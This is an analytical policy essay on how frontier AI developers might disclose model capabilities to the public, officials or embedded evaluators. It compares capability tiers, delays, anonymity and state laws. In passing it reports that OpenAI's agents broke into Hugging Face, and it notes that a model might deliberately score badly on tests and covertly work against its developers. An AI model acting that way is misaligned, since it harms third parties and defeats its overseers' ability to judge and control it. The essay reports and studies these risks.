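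Green and Long's two tests give conflicting answers for AI. Most leads at the frontier have been short, so a developer that reveals a capability usually gives away something its rivals would soon have had anyway, which favours openness. But rival AI companies can respond within weeks, far faster than the Soviet air defence forces, which favours concealment. The theory also covers countermeasures better than imitation. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) is a reply about the danger that the technology itself spreads, which is what defenders of secrecy in AI fear most.

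The tests work best for hacking, where an AI's advantage can disappear once defenders act. If a developer reports that its model can find serious flaws in widely used browsers, software companies may fix some of them. An intelligence agency that planned to use those flaws would then be worse off, so it might ask the developer not to report the capability even if the public would be safer knowing.

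Green and Long support their theory with a detailed study of how the United States handled anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War, which they say confirms their predictions. The study helps explain what officials chose to reveal, but doesn't show that they chose well. Those officials were also trying to help their own side win, whereas a disclosure law has to consider people who aren't competing.

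## Coarse tiers and delayed publication

Lawmakers could let developers publish a capability tier instead of detailed scores, or delay publication by several months. Either option would make the disclosures less useful to rivals and thieves, but legislators and voters would learn less or learn it later. Governments faced similar choices about how much to reveal, and when, as they showed rivals what a weapon could do while hiding how it worked.

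### Publishing the fact but not the method

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed an early version of this compromise in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball is a policy analyst, and Kokotajlo, whose team later wrote *AI 2040*, had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor had vetoed a few weeks earlier, but agreed that the public knew far too little about what the leading companies were building.

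Their rule applies when a developer first observes that a model has reached a "novel and major capability", measured under the developer's own safety plan. The public would learn that the model has the capability, but not how the developer achieved it. The federal AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) could announce the capability without naming the company.

Ball and Kokotajlo thought companies could conceivably build systems of world-changing capability that only their own staff and perhaps some top US officials knew about. They considered this a power imbalance that a republic shouldn't accept. They also wanted developers to publish redacted versions of their arguments that their internal models were safe, and wanted the law to protect whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection matters for the notices too, because employees may be the only people able to report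 that a developer failed to send one.

The rule takes effect very early, because a developer might observe a new capability while a model is still in training, long before release and sometimes before most staff can use it. But a developer can't observe a capability it hasn't tested for, so a company that tested its models only shortly before release could give notice late without breaking the rule. Lawmakers would therefore also have to set a minimum testing schedule.

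They would also need to define "novel". If it means new to the world, only the first developer to reach a capability has to report it, and the public never hears when a competitor catches up. People who worry about exclusive access would want to know that, because access would no longer be exclusive.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic draw their lines

Ball and Kokotajlo could rely on safety plans because the leading companies had begun to write them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Its High tier is for models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Critical tier is for models that create a new kind of risk. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium tiers in April 2025 because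 they played no part in its work on safeguards. Outsiders who see only the tiers therefore can't tell a harmless model from one just short of High.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, and another for automated research.

| Company and area | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
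|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the full engineering work without human help |
| Anthropic, biological and chemical weapons | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | CB-2: can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon |
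| OpenAI, AI research | High: is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic, AI research | None | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress |

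The two companies' tiers aren't comparable. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic judges CB-2 against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The thresholds for AI research differ much more. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace of progress, meaning two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81. A company whose AI had tripled the pace of progress would be over Anthropic's threshold, but it might still be at High on OpenAI's scale. A legislator who heard "High" from one company and "threshold crossed" from another could easily misjudge which was further ahead.

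The companies designed these tiers to decide which safeguards a model needs, so declaring that a model has reached one can restrict a company's own work. Under its framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. If the same tier also triggered a public notice, the company would have two reasons to delay declaring that a model had reached it. OpenAI did announce that Astra had reached Critical, but that was just weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when it had unusually strong reasons to be careful.

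Companies can also place a model in a tier as a precaution. Before Astra, OpenAI wrote that it was planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity. If a company rates a model High as a precaution, outsiders can't tell whether its tests found the capability or failed to rule it out.

A model can also fall short of a tier and still be dangerous, so disclosing only the tier can leave out that danger. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 but acknowledged that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

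### What OpenAI's notices about Astra left out

OpenAI's announcements about Astra are the closest real example of the rule that Ball and Kokotajlo wanted. OpenAI had promised to publish results under its framework only for major deployments, but it went further with Astra and told the public about the model while it was still weeks from release.

Readers of the 7 August notice learned that Astra was a significant advance in hacking and programming and that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the Critical level. They couldn't tell whether the company thought the chance was 5% or 95%, and they waited 25 days for the answer. Defenders could only prepare in a general way, because OpenAI didn't name any software that Astra had broken into.

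OpenAI kept most of the useful detail for the system card, which it published on the day of release. In the browser trial, Astra's first working attack took 29 hours, against a version that lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Someone who knew only that Astra was rated Critical would not have known how long the attacks took, and would probably have expected Irregular to find a more dangerous model.

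The tiers were least informative about AI research, the ability that matters most if a developer can use a lead to gain a bigger one. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 bugs from its own research projects that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 bugs. OpenAI called this a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was below the score that would suggest the High tier, so a notice that gave only tiers would have shown no change.

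In biology, too, Astra improved without changing tier. On a new test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Sol scored 0.30 and Astra scored 0.40, a third of the way from Sol's score to OpenAI's provisional threshold for Critical, 0.60. Scores on two other tests for Critical biology barely changed, so the protein result may be a poor guide to the wider risk. Outsiders could weigh these results only because OpenAI published the scores.

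Competitors also learned things from the notices that a capability tier wouldn't reveal. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 1 September it added that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, and that larger runs for future versions of Astra had been among those it held back. A competitor could estimate how much time OpenAI had lost and conclude that a successor was on the way. A law like Ball and Kokotajlo's wouldn't require OpenAI to disclose these details, because they concern its schedule rather than what its model can do.

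OpenAI kept its launch date private. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that on 1 September, two days before release began, the company declined to give a time frame.

### How late is too late?

The simplest rule would require developers to report a model's capabilities when they release it, since they usually write a system card then anyway. But companies are often in a great hurry to launch, so staff would rush any report that held them up, and safety researchers would lose time they could have used better. Employees may also have been using the model for months before the release, and a thief might already have copied it.

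A duty that applies only at release could make hidden models more common, because a company could avoid weeks of testing, paperwork and bad headlines by keeping a new model in-house. The more the law demands at release, the stronger this incentive becomes. If the model is good at AI research, the rule could encourage the secret acceleration that its supporters fear.

Some advocates of transparency would therefore prefer a report every quarter, whether or not the company had launched anything. Companies would also have to report on any unreleased model that was clearly more capable than their public ones and that staff had used for longer than a set period. To keep costs down, lawmakers could exempt models below some absolute level of capability. They could also let companies publish a few months late, so that companies had time to decide what to disclose and were less likely to reveal a coming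 launch.

Stix and colleagues suggest requiring a report before internal use begins. That would give the earliest warning, but it would also add a deadline when companies are already rushing, and they would resist it. One weakness of quarterly reports is that outsiders would be using results from an older model as evidence about a newer one. Relying on older results is reasonable while progress is gradual and companies build in a safety margin, ideally with safeguards strong enough for any model they might train in the next six months. If AI made research much faster, quarterly reports would be too slow.

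Anthropic already does something close to this voluntarily. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promises a risk report every three to six months, which may also cover internal models. The public learned about Model 2 from a 186-page report in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains but doesn't intend to release. Staff nevertheless used it heavily for programming and other work. A rule that applied only at release would never have required Anthropic to mention it.

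Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. His view depended on Anthropic not quietly leaving out the worst. Anthropic decides which internal models to include and what to redact. In the public version of one report under its scaling policy, it said it had redacted text that could help people misuse AI, and commercially sensitive text where the public benefit didn't justify revealing it. It asked reviewers with access to the full text to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

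How much a delay costs depends on how fast models improve. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every *T* days, then over a delay of *d* days it grows by a factor of

2^(*d*/*T*)

METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from Anthropic and AISI were closer to four months. At those rates, if a company published a model's capabilities after a 90-day delay, it could by then have a model that handled tasks about 1.7 to 2 times as long.

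Several short delays can add up to a long one. Suppose that companies compile reports every 91 days, that each report covers internal models staff have used for at least 30 days, and that companies may wait another 90 days before publishing. A model that staff started using 29 days before one report would first appear in the next, 120 days after they started. The public would read about it after 210 days, or about seven months. Task length would have grown more than threefold in that time at the four-month rate, and about fivefold at METR's rate. Such a long lag would also make it easier for a company to break a shared pace without its rivals noticing.

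A 90-day delay would have made notices about recent models almost useless. OpenAI first reported that Astra might be Critical on 7 August, so with the delay it would have had to tell the public by 5 November, nine weeks after customers started using the model. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February, so its deadline would have been 25 May, seven weeks after the company voluntarily announced the model. The gap between internal and public models was probably two to five months in 2026, and a three-month delay would cover most or all of that. The public would learn something new from delayed notices only about models that companies kept internal for longer, though those are the models that most worry supporters of disclosure.

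A fixed delay would become less suitable as progress sped up. If lawmakers were willing to let task length grow by half before results were published, they could allow a delay of 71 days if task length doubled every four months, but only 52 if it doubled every 89 days. In Davidson's fast scenario, in which three years of progress take four months, a 90-day delay would hide what would have been more than two years of progress at the old pace.

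Software security offers an imperfect precedent for delay. OpenAI told the makers of the browser and operating system about the flaws Astra had found, and withheld the details from the public because some systems might still be unpatched. That delay makes people safer because the makers can fix the flaws in the meantime. But if a company delays the news that its model can do AI research, nobody outside the company can use the time to prepare, unless it has told officials in confidence.

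### One model under four rules

An invented case shows how the options compare. Alder, one of four frontier developers, finishes testing a new internal model on 1 March. The model succeeds about half the time on AI research tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The best model at any other developer, released or not, has the same success rate on 14-hour tasks. If task length doubles every four months, Alder is about six months ahead, because getting from 14 hours to 40 takes about one and a half doublings. Alder's safety plan has a tier called High for models that can handle tasks of 30 hours or more.

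| Rule | What a legislator learns | What a rival learns | What a thief learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores at once | Alder has a model that handles 40-hour tasks | It is about six months behind, and it knows which research skills it needs to improve | Alder has an unreleased model worth stealing |
| A tier at once | Alder has a model that handles tasks of at least 30 hours | It is at least four months behind | The same as with full scores |
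| A tier after 90 days | On 30 May, that Alder had such a model on 1 March | That it was at least four months behind in March | Alder had a model worth stealing, and probably has a better one now |
| An anonymous notice at once | One of the four developers has crossed its own threshold | One of the other three has | One of four companies is worth targeting |

With full scores, the legislator can see how large the jump is and ask Alder who is using the model and for what. Full scores still don't show how far Alder is ahead of other developers unless they also have to report on their internal models. If only a tier is published, but immediately, the legislator can ask Alder the same questions just as soon, but can't tell whether the model handles 31-hour tasks or 300-hour ones.

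Under the 90-day rule, Alder has used up half its lead before the legislator hears anything. If its progress has followed the trend, its best model can handle 67-hour tasks by then. If the legislature took three more months to act, rivals would be reaching Alder's March level just as it did so. If Alder had used the model to speed up its own research, it might be too far ahead by then for the new law to make much difference.

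The rival learns less from a tier than from full scores, and this advantage of tiers matters most in a close race. Suppose that the best rival model could handle 28-hour tasks instead of 14-hour ones. Full scores would show the rival that it was only two months behind, which could tempt it to cut safety work in a race that happens once and that a small lead is likely to decide. If Alder published only its tier, the rival would know that it was at least a couple of weeks behind, but not whether the gap was worth closing. A nervous rival might still guess that the race was close.

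Thieves learn almost as much from a tier as from full scores. They want to know which company to attack and when, and Alder tells them both as soon as it says it has a High model. The delay protects the March model somewhat better, because its weights will be out of date by June, but it does nothing against a thief who would accept whatever model Alder is currently using. Anonymity protects more, since a thief with no other information would pick the right company only one time in four.

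### Tiers too broad to show a growing lead

Publishing a tier immediately gives the legislator enough information to start asking questions and gives rivals less than full scores would. But the tier could then stay the same for more than a year while the company's models improved. Suppose the next tier above High begins at tasks of 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of work. Alder would stay at High for about 20 months if task length doubled every four months, and about 15 months if it doubled every 89 days. Its rivals would start reaching High a few months after Alder, and the public would see four companies at the same tier. Alder's reports would look the same whether it was six months ahead of them or a year ahead and pulling away.

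OpenAI's two levels for AI research are similarly far apart. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that the upper level, Critical, applies far too late. Progress must run at five times the usual speed for "several months" before a model reaches it. If that means six months, a company could make 30 months of normal progress before the threshold applied, which the post rounds up to about three years. The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or say how outsiders could measure one. OpenAI can declare a model Critical earlier if it judges the model to be a superhuman research scientist, but the post dismisses that condition because it includes no test and would also be met too late to be useful.

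The post proposes that OpenAI stop development when an independent body judges that a model can complete two-month tasks half the time by METR's measure. A series of similar thresholds would also work for disclosure. If Alder had to report when its models reached 32, 64 and 128 hours on that measure, it would issue a notice every three or four months, and the public would know its level to within one doubling. The drawback is that its rivals would know it too. Testers would also need tasks that take people weeks or months, which are expensive to build.

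Requiring developers to include the date they first observed a capability would have much smaller drawbacks. If Alder reached High on 1 March and its nearest rival on 15 July, anyone could work out that Alder's lead at that threshold was four and a half months. Without dates, a delayed notice is especially misleading, because readers can't tell whether the capability is new or several months old.

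### Who sets the tiers

Under Ball and Kokotajlo's rule, each developer's own plan determines what it must disclose. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Astra's system card describes outside testing in biology and hacking, but only OpenAI's own tests for AI research. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* found the same pattern in GPT-5.5's card.

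Companies also rewrite their plans. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year, including what it calls a "comprehensive rewrite" in February. Frequent revision is sensible while a company is still learning how to measure danger, but it makes the plans a poor basis for a legal duty, because a company could avoid reporting a model by raising the threshold before the model reached it. Anthropic also admits that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

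Regulators could set a common scale instead, but tests go out of date fast. OpenAI retired the hacking tests it had used to identify High models because its newer models scored too well on them, and Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort setting the company tried. A statute that named particular tests might be useless within a year. The law would probably work better if it described each tier by what a model can accomplish, such as finishing a month-long research project, and let an independent body choose and update the tests. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers have to analyse their risks and whether their analyses are good enough.

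### Hiding one company among four

If notices stayed anonymous, they would hide a company's launch plans, make it less embarrassing to report a dangerous model, and make it harder for a thief to choose a target. But Ball and Kokotajlo named only four companies at the frontier in 2024: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Any of them reading a notice about another would have three candidates, and could probably rule out one or two by looking at their released models.

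The wording of a notice could also identify the company. Each developer's safety plan has its own terms, so a notice that a model had reached "Critical" would point to OpenAI, and one that mentioned CB-2 would point to Anthropic. The government institute would have to translate every notice into neutral terms, which would be much easier if all developers used the same tiers.

Even a carefully worded notice might not stay anonymous for long. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after its first notice, and the system card would have shown which company the notice was about. People have already talked to reporters about unreleased models, so a journalist might identify the company even sooner.

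Anonymity is weakest when one company is far ahead, because outsiders can then guess which one it is. It works best when several developers are similarly capable, but exclusive access is less dangerous then anyway. Anonymity would also hinder legislators more than thieves. A spy agency trying to steal a model can investigate all four companies at once, but a committee can't easily question an unnamed chief executive about who is using the model. The institute's staff would know the name, so they could ask the company the committee's questions if the law let them demand answers.

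## Telling officials or auditors instead of the public

An institute that publishes anonymous notices has to know which company each notice is about. Lawmakers could go further and require developers to give detailed results to officials or auditors, while the public hears little or nothing. By the end of 2026, California had a confidential channel for reports on internal models, New York was about to open one, and Anthropic and OpenAI had let outside evaluators into their offices.

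### What governments already require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, such a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The company reports every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The Legislature exempted these summaries from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists can't use that law to get them.

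A summary of risk reveals less than a capability level. The company doesn't have to give the state a test score, the date when staff started using a model, or a list of who uses it. The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If a chief executive personally directed a model's hacking to seize power, that might not count. A company could therefore be far ahead of its competitors and honestly report that the risk was low.

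Each large developer publishes a safety framework, and a report when it releases a new model. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, companies may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The trade secret exemption is probably the easiest to stretch, since a company could claim that almost any detail of its work has commercial value.

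New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that companies will send their summaries every three months to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, anyone reporting a serious incident must tell the office whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The law firm Davis Polk notes that companies will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

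Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that they must alert the authorities within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The bigger change is a yearly audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers must hire independent auditors from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. The auditor must get access to all necessary materials and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

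An Illinois auditor might therefore see the scores of an unreleased model. But according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor's job is to check whether the company complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. A company that fully followed a weak framework could pass the audit even if its unreleased models were far more capable than anyone else's.

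The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the Code and SB 53. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model's risks by the time they put the model on the market. The Act also requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. EU officials may therefore learn that a large model exists before its release, but not what it can do.

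It isn't clear how far the Act covers models that a company never releases. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, but it adds that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

The United States briefly had a federal rule that reached further into development than any of these. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report to the government on their largest training runs, their protection of model weights and their safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover work planned for the next six months, so officials would have heard about some models before training began. President Trump revoked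 the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized its rule.

Its federal replacement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and outside auditors, but no court can enforce these promises.

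| Rule | Does it cover models used only internally? | What officials or auditors get | When | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Summaries of the company's own risk assessments | Every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses; incidents within 15 days | The summaries, and redacted parts of published documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | The same kind of summaries | Every three months from 2027, or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 72 hours | Redacted parts of published documents |
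| Illinois's SB 315 | Only where the company's framework covers them | An auditor's access to the materials needed to check compliance | Yearly from 2028; incidents within 72 hours | Redacted parts of published documents |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear | A full risk report on each model | By the time the model is on the market | Most of the report |
| US rule of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Yes, including models in training | Training plans, security measures and safety-test results | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | Nearly everything |
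| White House Accord | Left to each company and its auditors | Whatever the auditors negotiate | No legal deadline | Whatever the company and its auditors agree |

Even the strictest current rules might reveal little about Alder, the invented developer whose new model handles 40-hour research tasks. Suppose Alder sends California a summary on 28 February and finishes testing the model the next day. It doesn't have to send another until the end of May, when half of its six-month lead has gone. In that one, Alder might say only that it considers the risk of catastrophe low. State officials might not learn that the model handles 40-hour tasks, or that the chief executive has reserved most of the company's chips for it.

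A current court case suggests that officials find it hard to get more information from companies than the companies want to give. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026 and sent OpenAI a subpoena. He sued the company on 16 November for public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

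No court has tested these claims, and a state suing a company has reason to make it look secretive. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and told the affected organisations. Still, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta says the state doesn't know the true extent of the danger because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". California had a law on internal models in force throughout 2026, but its attorney general evidently didn't think he had learned enough.

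### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from Congress

Both companies favour a federal law. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework, publish a system card when they release a model, and face legal penalties for lying about whether they comply. Under that plan, the public would have learned little about a model before its release. In September 2026, Amodei went much further and called for mandatory risk assessments of internal deployment.

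OpenAI's position has also changed. In August 2025 it asked California's governor to treat companies as complying with state law if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, less than two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

A company that has to satisfy three states and the EU saves money if one federal rule replaces them all, so its support for regulation doesn't prove that it wants strict regulation. The details of a proposal matter more than whether companies support it. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft bill from two members of Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license independent organisations to audit large developers. That would at least stop companies from hiring any auditor they liked.

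Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it won't publish everything itself because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Capability levels don't obviously fall into either group, except in areas such as biological weapons, where detailed results could guide an attacker. Anthropic also let METR publish capability scores in November, so its case for confidential evaluators is much stronger for methods than for scores.

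### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety group Apollo Research, argues that such tests couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed embedded evaluators instead. He committed Anthropic to using them without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

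The companies then had to decide what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had written that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Within days Anthropic had softened its position, according to one of the reporters' sources.

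On 15 October Anthropic announced that staff from METR, an outside evaluator, were working inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

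Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That would pay for a lot of expertise, but it would also give Accenture a valuable partnership to lose if it published something damaging. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

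OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups. Their tasks are quite specific:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning and may test its monitoring systems.
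- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to staff. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

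Apollo Research has more freedom to publish than its access to OpenAI might suggest. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's two reports, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned only from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work essential.

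The bigger weakness for the problem of hidden leads is that none of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to measure how capable its best internal model is. They study alignment and safeguards, which is reasonable after agents misbehaved over the summer. METR's study of Anthropic's pace in October is the outside work that has come closest to measuring a hidden lead. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

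That study also shows what readers lose when an auditor reports its conclusions without the evidence. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence that Anthropic had made it leave out. It also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who trust METR learn a good deal from its conclusions, but those who would have interpreted the evidence differently have no way to dispute them.

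### Telling rivals that nobody is ahead

Independent evaluators with access to several companies' unreleased models could reassure each company about its rivals. A company that suspects a rival of hiding a much better model has a reason to speed up its own work. It won't believe the rival's denial, but it might believe an evaluator who had examined the rival's models.

Suppose the four leading developers, including Alder, agree that none of them will train a model able to handle tasks longer than 48 hours before a certain date. Once a month, on-site evaluators at each company run the same agreed tests on its best internal model and publish one word, "under" or "over", but nobody publishes the score.

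Alder's model handles 40-hour tasks and its closest rival's handles 14-hour tasks, so the evaluators report all four companies as "under" the 48-hour limit. The rival could previously only guess at Alder's lead, but now knows it is at most about seven months, because getting from 14 hours to 48 takes 1.8 doublings of four months each. It doesn't learn that the lead is actually six months, or which of the other three companies is in front. The limit could rise on a schedule, doubling every eight months instead of every four if the companies wanted to advance at half the current speed.

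Monthly notices would also make cheating on such an agreement less rewarding. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that secretly exceeded an agreed half-speed pace gained three months if it could hide its models for six months. If evaluators caught it within one month, it would gain about two weeks.

Another option is to pool the scores and publish only whether any company's lead exceeds, say, three months. That answers the question more directly, but one organisation would have to see every company's results. This could be possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models in the same month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But according to the Reuters story, the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A common limit avoids this problem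 because each team of evaluators needs to know only its own company's score.

Either version works only if the evaluators have seen the company's best model. Apollo's access at OpenAI covers selected models and agreed periods, so Apollo couldn't certify that no better one exists. An evaluator could look for hidden models by comparing the company's list of models with its records of chip use, because training or running a large model takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic treats such records as too sensitive to publish, but could show them to an evaluator who had signed a confidentiality agreement. A model might also do badly on the tests on purpose, in which case Apollo's work on whether models deceive their developers would help more than another capability test.

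The notices themselves could cause trouble. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that in a one-shot race between bitter rivals, news that nobody is far ahead could be dangerous. The first notice that a model was "over" would also be alarming, perhaps more so than a score, since nobody would know how far over it was. The companies would need to agree in advance on a response, such as a pause in training until the others had caught up or the evaluators were satisfied with the safeguards.

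### Could the US-China dialogue carry such assurances?

Notices from American developers would do little to calm a race with China unless Chinese developers gave similar ones. The two governments now have a forum where they could discuss this. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Beijing calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

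Governments have used such arrangements before to share limited information with rivals. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile test launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. They didn't have to reveal how the missiles worked. Washington could likewise tell Beijing that no American developer had a model above an agreed level in hacking, virology or automated AI research, the three areas that Hendrycks and colleagues consider most dangerous.

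But each side could detect missile launches with its own satellites and radar, while neither can watch the other train a model. A Chinese official would have to trust an American nonprofit's report about American companies, and also trust that the US government had no secret project. American officials would have even less to go on, since no Chinese developer took part in METR's exercise. Neither country could verify an assurance sent through this channel until both allow evaluators that the other side trusts, or the automated inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

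The dialogue could still prepare for an exchange of assurances. The two governments would first need to agree on what to measure, and they could try out a common set of tests on models that are already public without revealing any secrets. Even if the talks went no further, shared tests would let each country describe a dangerous model to the other in the same terms during an emergency.

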